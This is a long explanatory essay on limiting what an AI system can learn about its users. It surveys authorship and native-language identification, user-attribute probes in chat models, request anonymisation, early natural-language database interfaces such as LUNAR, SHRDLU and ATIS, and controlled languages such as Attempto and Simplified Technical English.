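Clues to a writer's first language depend more on the wording. In *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, Zhang and Salle (2023) had GPT-4 identify people's first languages from English essays they had written for a language test. With 11 languages to choose from, it was right 91.7% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing. To justify its answers, it cited spelling errors, sentence structure and phrases translated directly from the other language.

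GPT-4 had only one text per person, but these essays averaged 348 words, according to *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (2024), while the bracket request has 28. Essays may also contain cultural references unrelated to grammar. *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (2025) uses essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers partly to examine how far models rely on such references and on national stereotypes.

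Recognising an individual author usually takes even more text. *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (2014) compares how writers use common words such as "of" and "the". Given texts of 1,000 to 3,000 words, and 100,000 words of known writing by each candidate, the method picked the right author from two candidates 89.4% of the time and from ten candidates 70.0%.

The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* gives other examples of how much length matters. Eder (2015) put the minimum for reliable attribution of English novels at about 5,000 words, and found that more than 60% of attributions were wrong at 1,000 words. Kiefer and colleagues (2026) studied the easier task of verification, in which a system decides whether the same person wrote two texts. In German, F1 rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900. The score at 25 words is only about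 0.11 above what a program would get by always answering "yes" if half the pairs had the same author (0.67).

The strongest recent models can sometimes name an author from one text. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the language model Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 13.8% of stories under 500 words and 43.3% of stories over 4,000 words. Each group had only about 30 stories, so the lower figure represents four. The model also identified who wrote about 30% of Reddit comments. When the researchers repeated the Reddit test five times, it was right every time for 25% of the comments and wrong every time for 63.2%. It was far more reliable with familiar authors, so an engineer who has published nothing would presumably be much harder to name.

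Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used many messages per person and relied mostly on content. In one experiment, they split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and had language models match them. When the system was set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it correctly matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had only one film in common, and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared at least ten. This suggests that a single ordinary detail rarely identifies anybody.

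### A user's attributes inside a chat model

A model could also infer a user's traits without stating them in its output. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such inferences in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chat model. They had language models write thousands of conversations, averaging 7.5 turns, in which the user had a specified age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the model's internal activity.

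After each conversation, the researchers added a sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and applied the probe at the end of that sentence. On conversations held out of training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also trained probes on the activity at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. These probes were right 91% to 96% of the time, so the information was already there when the model was about to reply, even with no added sentence to prompt it.

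It also affected the replies. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues shifted its internal activity towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The results with real people are less convincing. Nineteen participants talked to the model about clothes, travel and exercise, and after six turns it had inferred their age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues didn't ask about socioeconomic status. But all the participants had degrees, at least 17 were in the "adult" age group, and 11 were women, so guessing "adult woman with a college education" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time on average.

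The synthetic conversations are therefore the best evidence that a chat model represents its user, though invented users may fit stereotypes more closely than real ones. Accuracy with real people also improved as the conversations went on, so a model could probably infer less about its user from a single request.

### How many bits a request can carry

If a user can choose from *N* possible commands, one command can reveal at most log₂ *N* bits of information. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a simulated room to put any of ten objects in either of two places. This makes 20 commands, so each carries at most 4.3 bits. Another of their tasks has 80 nouns, for a maximum of 6.3 bits.

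Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text carries about one bit per character, because readers can predict much of it from what came before. A request of 150 characters could therefore carry about 150 bits. Singling out one living person takes only 33 bits, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

By comparison, a command chosen from a set of 20 could at best narrow the world's population to about 400 million people. This isn't much protection if the system has few users. Singling out one of 16 engineers takes only four bits, so in principle a single command could do it.

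These figures are ceilings, and nobody obtained them by measuring what requests reveal. If *A* is the author and *R* is the request, then

I(*A*; *R*) ≤ H(*R*) ≤ log₂ *N*.

Here H(*R*) is the average information in a request, and I(*A*; *R*) is the mutual information between the request and its author. The two are equal only if knowing the author lets you predict the request exactly. In practice, most of a technical request describes the task, and many people could have asked for the same thing.

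Suppose a system has equal numbers of users in schools and hospitals, and 60% of the school users write "pls" but only 40% of the hospital users do. Whether a request contains "pls" then carries one bit of information, but only about 0.03 bits of that are about where the user works. The 150-bit estimate is an average for typical English. Unusual spellings are harder to predict, so a request full of them could carry more.

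A reader also needs background knowledge to use these clues. Someone who doesn't know the figures of 60% and 40% learns nothing about the workplace from "pls". "Must to hold" is evidence about a person's first language only if the reader knows that learners make this mistake, and "hook turn" suggests Melbourne only if the reader knows where people make hook turns. A restricted AI without such knowledge could receive the same 150 bits and learn very little about the author.

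This protects against inferences from the user's wording, but much less against what the user states outright, such as the engineer's remark that her director hates delays. Free-form requests also probably require a language model, which would bring in much of the missing background. A fixed list of commands avoids both problems because users no longer choose the wording, although the list may contain traces of its designers' purposes.

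### Rewriting requests in neutral wording

A designer who wants to keep free-form requests could have a separate program rewrite each one before the restricted AI receives it. The bracket request might become "Design an aluminium bracket for a sump pump. Load: 12 kg. Factor of safety: 2." The rewrite removes the informal spelling, the grammatical mistakes, and the mentions of the school and the deadline. If the program uses the same spelling for everyone, "aluminium" no longer reveals anything about the user either.

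Deleting names and numbers doesn't hide a writer's personal details very well. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to replace places, people, organisations, dates, ages and similar details in the Reddit comments with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Across the attributes they tested, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% where the original clue was most obvious, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% where it was hardest to spot.

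*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that anonymises text by rewriting it, using a language model's own inferences about the author to guide the changes. The method protected privacy better than commercial anonymisers and left the text more useful.

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people short synthetic online comments, told them what a language model could infer from each, and asked them to rewrite each one to prevent the inference without changing the meaning. The participants succeeded 28% of the time, and ChatGPT with a simple prompt succeeded 50% of the time.

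In one comment, a taxi driver mentioned that people respected the driver more for "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still revealed the job, while ChatGPT removed the driving altogether. This was typical. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, leaving something out 63%, and making it more general 67%. (Wang and colleagues tried to include equal numbers of successes and failures in this sample, so the percentages are useful only for comparing strategies.)

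Neutral wording therefore removes little of the information in the topic, and a technical request has to include its topic. The restricted AI has to know that the bracket is for a pump. It may also need to know about the basement, because damp air affects the choice of metal. The rewriting program could replace "basement" with a humidity figure, which reveals less about the building. The deadline is harder to disguise. If it rules out slow manufacturing methods, the program has to pass on something like "available within three days", and the AI can still infer that someone is in a hurry.

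The experiments tested rewriting against language models that already had extensive knowledge about people. A restricted AI with less background knowledge should infer less from the same text, so rewriting may protect its users better than the experiments suggest.

But the rewriting program needs that knowledge itself, both to understand the original request and to decide which details are merely personal. If it removes a detail that matters, the restricted AI can't detect the omission. In the bracket request, "school" looks like a fact about the user's employer, but it is also the only hint that children might try to hang from the bracket.

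## Language interfaces for narrow domains before large language models

Decades before large language models, computer programs could give sensible answers to typed English questions, as long as the questions kept to one subject. Their designers wrote the grammar and dictionary by hand instead of training the programs on huge collections of text, so anyone who read the code could see nearly everything the programs contained about people. A restricted AI could use the same methods if those methods gave it enough English to work with.

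### A question about moon rocks

William Woods and colleagues built LUNAR in the early 1970s so that geologists could question a NASA database about the rocks Apollo astronauts brought back. The system had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of chemical analyses with 13,000 entries. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) follows one question through the program: "What is the average modal plagioclase concentration for lunar samples that contain rubidium?" Plagioclase is a mineral, and "modal" specifies its concentration in the sample as a whole.

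1. The parser works out the grammatical structure. It finds the verb "is", a subject built around "average", and a clause, "that contain rubidium", attached to "samples".
2. A second component, the interpreter, looks up rules for the important words. The rule for "is" makes the program print whatever the subject refers to.
3. The rule for "average" needs a set of numbers. The rule for "concentration", when "modal" comes before it, supplies the table entries that give the overall amount of a mineral in a sample.
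4. "Samples" becomes the list of all samples in the database, and "contain rubidium" becomes a test that each sample has to pass. The dictionary replaces the names of the two substances with the database's codes, PLAG and RB.
5. The result is a small program that goes through the samples, keeps those containing RB, collects their overall PLAG figures, and prints the average.

In LUNAR, the meaning of "contain" is a procedure that checks the table and returns true or false, and that of "sample" is a procedure that lists the samples. Neither procedure involves people, and much of the knowledge LUNAR needed to resolve ambiguity was also about rocks. In "Give me the average analysis of breccias for all major elements", the last four words could modify "give", "analysis" or "breccias" (a type of rock). Choosing correctly requires knowing that chemists analyse samples for elements.

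LUNAR's defaults contained a little knowledge of how geologists ask questions. If a question about concentration didn't mention a sample, LUNAR applied it to every sample, because a programmer had guessed in advance that this was what the user would mean.

Lunar scientists tried a preliminary version of LUNAR at a conference in 1971. According to Woods, it understood and correctly answered 78% of their questions. Another 12% failed because of clerical mistakes, such as errors in the dictionary, and 10% because of serious problems with parsing or interpretation. This was impressive for its time, since the scientists had no instructions on how to phrase their questions. But the figures cover only questions about the contents of the database and exclude comparatives, which LUNAR couldn't yet handle. Woods acknowledges that nobody fully tested the system in everyday use.

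### A command to a robot arm

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT around 1970, carried out commands as well as answering questions. *SHRDLU the Robot* describes a simulation of a robot arm above a table of coloured toy blocks, with a keyboard for the user and a screen showing the arm's movements. Winograd explains in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* that the system combined a complete grammatical analysis of each sentence with information about the rest of the conversation and about the world.

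One of Winograd's commands was "Pick up a big red block", at a time when a green pyramid was sitting on the block.

1. The parser recognises a command, with "pick up" as the verb and "a big red block" as its object.
2. The program turns the object into a description and searches its record of the table for something that fits. Because the user typed "a", any match will do.
3. The definition of "pick up" sets the goal of grasping the block and raising the hand.
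4. A planning procedure works out what this requires. The hand can only grasp a block that has nothing on top of it, so the program adds the goal of clearing the block.
5. The program finds an empty space, moves the pyramid there, then goes back to grasp and lift the block.

SHRDLU used knowledge of how blocks stack to account for the pyramid, which the user had not mentioned. A bracket-design program could similarly work out a load the engineer hadn't given. When a word like "it" could refer to more than one block, SHRDLU could state which one it had chosen and continue. It could also explain why it had moved something by looking up the goal that the move served. These abilities required no knowledge of human psychology.

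It's hard to know how well SHRDLU would have worked for people other than Winograd. The best-known evidence is his own conversation with it, and he knew what it could understand.

### Grammars made of domain terms

LUNAR's grammar used ordinary categories such as noun and verb. Some later systems used a semantic grammar, whose categories are terms from the domain. One was LADDER, which answered questions about US Navy ships in the late 1970s.

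*Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) illustrates the difference with two toy grammars. The ordinary one has two question words ("what" and "which"), five nouns ("rock", "specimen", "magnesium", "radiation" and "light") and two verbs ("contains" and "emits"). Each question has a question word, a noun, a verb and another noun, in that order, so the grammar allows 2 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 100 questions. Many are nonsense, such as "which magnesium contains rock".

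The semantic grammar has these rules for questions about rocks:

- A specimen question is a specimen followed by something it emits or something it contains.
- A specimen is "which rock" or "which specimen".
- Something it emits is "emits" followed by "radiation" or "light".
- Something it contains is "contains" followed by "magnesium" or "calcium".

These rules allow only 2 × (2 + 2) = 8 questions, all of which make sense, so a user reveals at most three bits of information by choosing one. The categories also simplify processing, because a question about specimens can send the program straight to the table of specimens. If the user follows "which rock contains magnesium" with the single word "calcium", the new word can only replace "magnesium".

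*Human Engineering For Applied Natural Language Processing* (Hendrix, 1977) describes similar conveniences in LIFER, the tool that supplied LADDER's language component. LIFER could correct spelling and complete unfinished questions, and users could add synonyms and paraphrases. An engineer could presumably have defined "fiddly" in such a program as "has more than four screws". The program would then contain a fact about the engineer's tastes, but only because the engineer had entered it.

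### What "morning" means in a flight database

People need many more vague words to talk about air travel than about moon rocks or toy blocks. In the early 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a series of evaluations called ATIS (Air Travel Information System). Research groups tested their programs on the same questions about flights, which volunteers had asked aloud while planning trips, usually invented for the study. In many sessions, a hidden person did some of the computer's work.

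To mark the answers automatically, the evaluators had to agree on what the questions meant. They recorded their "Principles of Interpretation" in *Interpreting ATIS Queries re the Database* (1994). The table gives some of these rules.

| Phrase | Agreed meaning |
| --- | --- |
| "morning flight" | Leaves between midnight and noon |
| "red eye" | Departure from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m., with arrival from 5 a.m. to noon |
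| "around 4 o'clock" | Within 30 minutes of 4 o'clock |
| a fare of "about" some amount | Within 10% of that amount |
| "cheap" fare | An economy fare that isn't in booking class Y |
| airport "near" a city | An airport that serves the city |
| flight "with a meal" | A flight with at least a snack |
| "preferably" | No effect: the preference becomes a requirement |

Some of these rules are odd. A flight that leaves at 1 a.m. and arrives at 6 a.m. is both a red eye and a morning flight. A traveller who would "preferably" fly nonstop gets no flights if every flight has a stop. But the rules are easy to inspect, so anyone who disagrees with one can see exactly what to change. A table in the flight database listed many of the times of day, including "morning".

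The evaluators also wrote down some pragmatic inferences. For example, "Can you show me the morning flights?" counts as a request for the flights rather than a question about the system's abilities. Their guidelines for system builders add that a program can probably ignore a reading that breaks one of Grice's maxims, such as "Be relevant", if another reading breaks none.

In one hypothetical case, a traveller sees a list of flights, asks which ones serve breakfast and learns that none do. The traveller then asks, "Which ones have stops?" "Ones" could mean the whole list or the flights that serve breakfast. The annotators, who prepared the reference answers, rule out the second reading because the traveller already knows there are no such flights. A programmer could write this as a rule, "never search a list the user knows to be empty", without giving the program a general ability to reason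 about what people know.

The written rules left some judgments to the annotators. When the speaker clearly didn't intend the strict reading, annotators could accept another one as well. They also decided whether context made a reading unreasonable, and used their own sense of English to decide what a question was about. A restricted AI in everyday use wouldn't have an annotator to make these judgments.

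By the last evaluation in December 1994, the best programs correctly answered more than 90% of the answerable questions when given typed transcripts. The rules did not count a question as answerable if it needed arithmetic, asked about the calendar (the date of next Thursday, for example), or asked where passengers change planes, though a real traveller could easily ask any of these.

### Users who can't tell what the system accepts

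Users of such a program have to keep to the English it accepts without knowing exactly what its limits are. *Habitability* (Watt, 1968) calls a language "habitable" if its users can express themselves without straying into sentences it doesn't allow. Watt argued that any practical English interface needs a habitable subset of English, but that a subset containing every sentence appropriate to an interesting subject would be impossibly large. The subset also has to fit what people really say, which isn't always grammatical.

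Androutsopoulos and colleagues report that Masque, a program that answered questions about geography, understood "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but couldn't handle the same question without the second "bordering". A user who succeeded with the first version would expect the second to work, and a user whose question fails may give up on similar questions that the program could have answered.

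Users could not always tell whether a program lacked the words or the information to answer a question. If a database contained no salaries, a user might keep rewording a question about them. Some programs reduced this problem by reporting why they had failed, for example because of an unknown word or an unknown concept. People also tended to assume that a program that handled English must have common sense, which most of these programs lacked.

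Users adapt their language to some extent. In experiments around 1980 with an English interface called REL, people solving a set problem kept their sentences to about seven words and used the shortcuts they were given. They also simplified their language when working on the problem with another person, so the task may have influenced them more than the machine did.

In a later experiment described by Androutsopoulos and colleagues, 55 people, ranging from computer novices to programmers, received some training and then looked for information using an English interface, a graphical interface and SQL, the standard formal language for querying databases. No interface was best overall, and performance was about the same on most queries. English seemed to help when a query combined many tables or differed from those in the training. This is a modest advantage for an interface that was supposed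 to require no training, but it suggests that English is most helpful when people have to ask for something new.

Another solution was to show people what they could ask. In a system called NLMENU, users built each question by choosing words from menus, such as "Find", then "color", then "of", then "parts". After each choice, the program used a semantic grammar to determine which words could come next and offered only those, so it could interpret every finished question. But the menus became tedious for long questions, and users couldn't ask for anything the designers hadn't anticipated.

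### Why each subject needed new work

In 1985, the research firm Ovum predicted that English interfaces would be a standard option for database users by 1987. This didn't happen. Androutsopoulos and colleagues think the main reasons were the success of graphical and form-based interfaces and the problems of English interfaces, including their long and tedious set-up.

Semantic grammars were the hardest to move to a new subject. A rule that "contains" must come before a substance is useless for questions about salaries, so LADDER needed a new grammar for every application. LUNAR's kind of grammar could be partly reused, because sentence structure doesn't depend on the topic. Woods had designed his method of interpretation for airline timetables before he used it for moon rocks. But someone who knew the subject still had to supply the new words, their meanings and the location of the answers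 in the database.

Designers tried to make this easier with programs that prompted the person setting up the system for the necessary information. To add the verb "exceed" to Masque, an engineer typed in its forms, stated that its subject and object were numbers, and linked it to the test "greater than". In a system called TEAM, the database's administrator answered the questions. For a table of computer chips, these included whether people can say "Who are the processors?" and which pronoun to use. The answers, "no" and "it", established that processors aren't people, which TEAM couldn't have inferred from the table.

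Parlance, a commercial system, let users define new terms in English. One published example defines a rich employee as someone who earns over $100,000 a year, and another defines a yuppie by age, education and income. Parlance could then find all the yuppies in a company, but it couldn't infer anything about how they think.

In the 1990s, researchers began to replace handwritten rules with rules that a program learned from examples. John Zelle and Raymond Mooney at the University of Texas collected 250 questions about US geography from 50 undergraduates who knew nothing about the system. They paired each question with the correct database query, and their program learned from these pairs to translate questions into queries. It did better than an existing handwritten interface for the same database.

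This collection, GeoQuery, later grew to 880 questions. In 2005, Luke Zettlemoyer and Michael Collins trained a system on 600 of them and tested it on the other 280. It answered 79% of the test questions correctly. It gave no answer to about 49, but 96% of the answers it did give were correct. Giving no answer is a fairly good way for a restricted AI to fail, since the user knows to rephrase the question. The training set also contained very little about people beyond how students ask about rivers and states. But it was useful only for geography, and a new subject would have needed hundreds of new examples.

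### Database questions now that language models answer them

Large language models have removed most of this work. A developer can give a model a description of a database it has never processed before, and the model will translate users' questions into SQL. Users can phrase a question almost however they like, so they mostly no longer have to find out which wordings the system accepts.

Newer systems still write some wrong queries. On BIRD, a widely used test with questions about large, messy databases, the best systems in late 2025 got a little over 80% right, compared with about 93% for the people who set the human baseline. Stronger models may have closed that gap since, and some of BIRD's reference answers are wrong, so small differences between high scores mean little. These figures can't be compared directly with LUNAR's 78% or the ATIS results, because BIRD's questions are harder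 and nobody wrote a grammar for each database.

BIRD also includes human-written notes that explain what some questions mean in terms of the database. For example, a note might give the range of blood-test results that counts as normal. Somebody still has to supply such definitions, much as the ATIS evaluators had to define "morning". A language model can often guess them, but a wrong guess produces a query that runs without error and returns the wrong rows.

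Before large language models, a system called TQA translated its SQL queries back into English so that users could check them before relying on the answers. *NLI4DB* (2025), a review of the field, cites more recent projects that explain queries and their results in ordinary language. When a language model writes the query, a simple handwritten program can translate it back, so that the check doesn't depend on the model.

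This suggests a stricter version of the program that rewrites requests in neutral wording. A language model could turn the engineer's English into a formal query, and the engineer could check a plain-English translation of that query before the restricted AI received it. The restricted AI would then need no English, although the language model would still have the human knowledge.

The older approach keeps that knowledge out of the entire system. The ATIS rules contain facts about when people eat breakfast and what they mean by "cheap", but they fit in a short document and would be almost useless for deceiving anyone. The drawbacks are that coverage is narrow and specialists have to set the system up again for every subject. This tradeoff seems reasonable for a few dozen expert users who ask about the same things every day, but not for the general public.

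Even for experts, looking things up is easier than design. The answer to a geologist's question was already in the table, so LUNAR only had to connect words to entries. The same is true when an engineer asks for the lightest bracket in a catalogue. But if the engineer asks for a new bracket that is "easy to remove", somebody has to decide what that phrase requires before the program can search for a design, because no column in the database records how easy a bracket is to remove.

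## Controlled natural languages

A controlled natural language is a subset of a human language with restricted words, grammar and interpretation rules. Its designers choose these limits deliberately and publish them. LUNAR and Masque also accepted only part of English, but this was because their programmers couldn't cover the rest, and users discovered the limits when their questions failed. Users of a controlled language may still stray outside it, which was Watt's worry about habitability, but they can look up what they did wrong.

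*A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) lists 100 controlled languages based on English, the oldest from 1930. Kuhn counts a language only if English speakers can understand most of it intuitively. He considers it misleading and clearly too strict to call these languages subsets of English, because many of them depart from ordinary English in small ways. Attempto Controlled English, for example, requires a hyphen in "A steward waits-on the table" to show that "wait on" is a single verb.

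### Kuhn's four scales

Kuhn rates each language from 1 to 5 on four scales. English is at one end of every scale, and propositional logic, a very basic formal language, is at the other.

- Precision is how far the text alone determines the meaning, without any help from context.
- Expressiveness is the range of things the language can state. A language at level 5 can state anything one person can communicate to another.
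- Naturalness is how close the language is to ordinary English for a reader.
- Simplicity is how short an exact and complete description of the grammar and meaning could be. At level 5 it fits on one page, and at level 3 it takes more than ten. Nobody can write one for a language at level 1 or 2.

| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
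| English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Ford's Standard Language | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The simplicity scale is probably the most useful one for designers of restricted AI. Kuhn bases it on an imagined description of the language, which can leave out the vocabulary but must not rely on the reader's knowledge of any human language. If someone can write that description, a programmer can build an interpreter from it without training anything on human text.

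Kuhn's ratings also show that simplicity rises with precision across the languages (a correlation of 0.90) and falls with expressiveness (−0.82). Every language with the top rating for expressiveness has the bottom rating for simplicity. A designer who wants users to be able to say anything therefore has little reason to expect a short rulebook to be enough to interpret what they say.

### How Attempto turns a sentence into logic

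Researchers presented Attempto in 1996 as a language for software specifications. Its parser translates a text into a formula in first-order logic, which can state facts and rules about individual things.

The parser needs a dictionary. According to *Controlled English*, only function words, such as "every", "not" and "if", have a predefined meaning. For other words, the dictionary contains grammatical information, such as whether a noun is countable. Users can add words from their own field, and *Attempto Controlled English* explains that these take precedence over the built-in ones.

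A small grammar then determines which sentences are allowed. A simple sentence has a subject, a verb, whatever objects the verb needs, and optional additions such as "manually" or "in a bank". Writers can join simple sentences with words like "and", "or" and "if".

Many sentences that fit the grammar would still be ambiguous in ordinary English. Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* gives each of them one meaning.

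| Text | Meaning in Attempto |
| --- | --- |
| "Two girls lift a table." | They lift it together, in a single act |
| "Every customer types a code." | Different customers may type different codes |
| "A cat is an animal." | There is at least one cat that is an animal |
| "A man sees a dog of Mary and John." | The dog belongs to both Mary and John |
| "There is a blue ball. There is a red ball. John sees the ball." | John sees the red ball, because the text mentioned it last |

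These rules would settle several of the ambiguities that trouble requirements engineers. In the earlier aircraft alert, for example, Attempto would apply "and" before "or" (a comma before "and" reverses the order), though the client may have wanted the other reading. A fixed rule lets the writer, the machine and an inspector all arrive at the same meaning, but it's the intended meaning only if the writer knew the rule.

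People can misread a sentence in Attempto by relying on what they already know. Most people who read "A customer inserts a card with a code" will imagine a bank card that has a code, because they know about bank cards. But in Attempto, a phrase beginning with a preposition always modifies the verb, whether or not the result is plausible, so "with a code" describes the inserting, as if the customer were using the code to do it.

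To say that the card has the code, the writer needs a relative clause, which always modifies the noun just before it: "A customer inserts a card that carries a code." In simplified logic, the two sentences become:

- "with a code": ∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* ∃*e* [customer(*x*) ∧ card(*y*) ∧ code(*z*) ∧ insert(*e*, *x*, *y*) ∧ with(*e*, *z*)]
- "that carries a code": ∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* ∃*e* [customer(*x*) ∧ card(*y*) ∧ code(*z*) ∧ insert(*e*, *x*, *y*) ∧ carry(*y*, *z*)]

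Here ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and *e* is the act of inserting. The two formulas differ only in the last condition, which connects the code to the act in one and to the card in the other.

Before it produces a formula, the parser builds a discourse representation structure, a record of the whole text so far. *Specifying Logic Programs in Controlled Natural Language* defines this structure as a pair ⟨*U*, *Con*⟩, where *U* is a set of labels for the things in the text and *Con* is a set of conditions on them. After "A customer inserts a card that carries a code", *U* contains *x*, *y*, *z* and *e*, and *Con* contains the five conditions in the formula.

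If the next sentence is "The card is valid," the parser finds the card already in the record, *y*, and adds the condition valid(*y*). Each sentence is therefore an instruction to update the record, and the parser uses the record to work out what a word like "it" or "the card" refers to in later sentences.

The early Attempto system then translated the record into Prolog, a logic programming language. According to *Attempto*, the translation replaced labels like *x* and *y* with constants (0, 1 and so on), each standing for one unspecified thing. Users could ask questions in Attempto, and the system answered by logical inference from the text.

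### The system doesn't know what a customer is

No step in this process requires the system to know what a customer is. "Customer" is a bare predicate, a label that can apply to things and has no other content. *Discourse Representation Structures for ACE 5.5* (Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn, 2007) describes a notation that makes this clear, because it builds every basic condition from a few predefined predicates. In simplified form, customer(*x*) becomes object(*x*, customer), so the word "customer" is just an argument of the predefined predicate "object".

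If a user enters "Every customer owns a card" and "John is a customer", then asks whether John owns a card, the system can prove that he does. The proof would have the same form if the user had written "Every blick owns a dax" and "John is a blick". But the system can't prove that a person owns a card, because nobody has entered "Every customer is a person".

Anyone who has used a cash machine knows that an inserted card is inside the machine, that it can't also be in the customer's pocket, and that the customer probably wants money. An Attempto system has none of this information unless somebody states it. If the user leaves out a relevant fact, the system can't supply it from experience and won't detect that it's missing.

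This makes Attempto a slow way to give instructions, but it keeps out a great deal of human knowledge. Its parser needs no training on human text, which is the largest of the three routes by which such knowledge can enter. The vocabulary adds very little, apart from details such as which nouns "he" and "she" can refer to.

Individual requests can still bring in information about people. If the dictionary contains the words, an engineer can write "The director hates every delay", and the parser will record it as a fact. The system can infer little from that fact unless someone has also stated what people do when they hate something. A designer worried about such facts can leave "hate" out of the dictionary.

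Attempto's logic has limits too. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) gives the example "John seeks a unicorn." In first-order logic, this becomes "there is a unicorn that John seeks", but John can look for a unicorn even if none exist. Many design requests raise the same difficulty. An engineer who says she needs a bracket wants someone to make it, and isn't claiming that it already exists.

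Numbers are another weak point. According to the same work, the parser attaches the "two" in "two birds" to the noun almost like an adjective, so it doesn't have its proper logical meaning. Kuhn notes that many conclusions involving plurals or words like "must" require extra rules that Attempto's definition doesn't include. Two developers could supply different rules and get different conclusions from the same text.

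### Simplified Technical English and its human readers

Simplified Technical English has a similar name but a very different purpose. The aerospace industry developed it in the late 1970s for aircraft maintenance manuals, where a mechanic who misunderstands a complicated sentence might cause an accident. According to ASD, the European aerospace and defence association that owns the standard, airlines requested it, and 80% of them were in countries where English wasn't the main language.

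The current version, Issue 9, came out in January 2025. It has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, most of which have one meaning and one part of speech. The dictionary also lists about 1,200 words to avoid and suggests alternatives. Companies can add their own technical nouns and verbs. Issue 9 reworded 31 rules and updated 555 dictionary entries, but it introduced no new rules.

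TechScribe's *ASD Simplified Technical English* gives examples of the dictionary's rules. "Oil" is a noun, so a writer can't tell a mechanic to "oil the valve". "Follow" means "come after", not "obey", so "Follow the safety instructions" becomes "Obey the safety instructions". The language also limits descriptive sentences to 25 words.

These rules remove some of the ambiguity in ordinary English, but the reader must still supply common sense. "Obey the safety instructions" is clear to a mechanic who knows which instructions apply and what they are meant to prevent. An Attempto system could not work out from that sentence what to do. Kuhn gives Simplified Technical English the same low simplicity rating as English because its rules only restrict a language that the reader already knows.

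Ford's Standard Language, which dates from 1990, is somewhere in between. Engineers use it to write assembly instructions such as "APPLY GREASE TO RUBBER O-RING AND CORE OPENING". Every sentence is a command that starts with a verb, so a program can read it, list the parts needed and calculate how long the work will take. The calculation presumably requires figures for how fast people work, so the program contains a little harmless information about them.

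### Does simplified English help people understand procedures?

The industry adopted Simplified Technical English when there was little evidence that it worked. According to Jahchan (2016), critics accused its developers of relying on intuition and anecdotes, and researchers tested it in a series of studies in the mid-1990s.

One experiment gave native and non-native English speakers aircraft maintenance procedures written with or without the rules. It measured how well the readers understood the procedures, whether they could find information in them, and how long the readers took. The simplified versions significantly improved comprehension of the more complex documents. This is reasonable support for the rules, since misunderstandings are most likely in complex procedures.

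More recently, Wang and Friginal (2025), in *From Tradition to Innovation?*, compared maintenance manuals for older and newer versions of one airliner, using 8.2 million words of text. The newer manuals had a plainer and more accessible style. But Wang and Friginal also examined eight linguistic features separately and found that simplifying the language could remove things that help readers understand it.

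Wang and Friginal's review of earlier research gives two likely reasons. Common words tend to have more meanings than rare ones, so replacing a technical term with an everyday word can add ambiguity. A dictionary that permits one meaning per word should reduce this problem. Splitting long sentences can also remove the words that connect ideas. Readers then have to work out the connections themselves, and the review cites research in which only readers who already knew a lot about the subject benefited from such text.

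Given "The tank contains fuel vapour. Do not use a lamp that has a damaged cable", a trained mechanic can usually infer that the cable might make a spark and ignite the vapour. A system without that knowledge cannot connect the two sentences. Shorter sentences are easier for a machine to parse, but they may require it to infer more.

### Reading a controlled language is easier than writing one

Kuhn also tested whether people understand Attempto, using diagrams he called ontographs. An ontograph shows a small invented world, with symbols for people and objects and arrows for relations such as "sees" or "helps". Participants read a statement and decide whether it is true in the diagram, so the experimenter does not have to explain the statement in ordinary English.

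Sixty-four people, none of them specialists in logic or computer science, judged statements in Attempto and in a simplified version of Manchester OWL syntax, a notation that arranges words like "not" and "some" into formulas such as "Pizza and not (hasTopping some FishTopping)". They judged about 91% of the statements correctly in Attempto and about 86% in the other notation, and they needed less time with Attempto. Guessing would have given 50%, so both languages were fairly easy to understand after a short introduction.

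The test suits its purpose, but the diagrams left out most of what makes instructions difficult. Every statement was either true or false in a small world that the participants could see. Participants didn't have to decide whether a statement was a sensible request or whether it omitted something.

Writing is harder because the author has to choose a sentence that has the right meaning under the rules. In another experiment, 20 untrained people added facts to AceWiki, a wiki that accepts only Attempto. Its editor offers the words that could come next, so users can't easily write an ungrammatical sentence. About 80% of the sentences they wrote were correct. Most of the rest were acceptable Attempto but weren't both true and sensible.

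An error rate of one in five would be much too high for engineering instructions, although trained engineers should do better than first-time users. More worryingly, the editor can't detect such errors. Somebody who writes "A bracket is corrosion-resistant" probably means all brackets, but Attempto takes it to mean that at least one bracket is. The sentence is grammatical, so the system will accept it.

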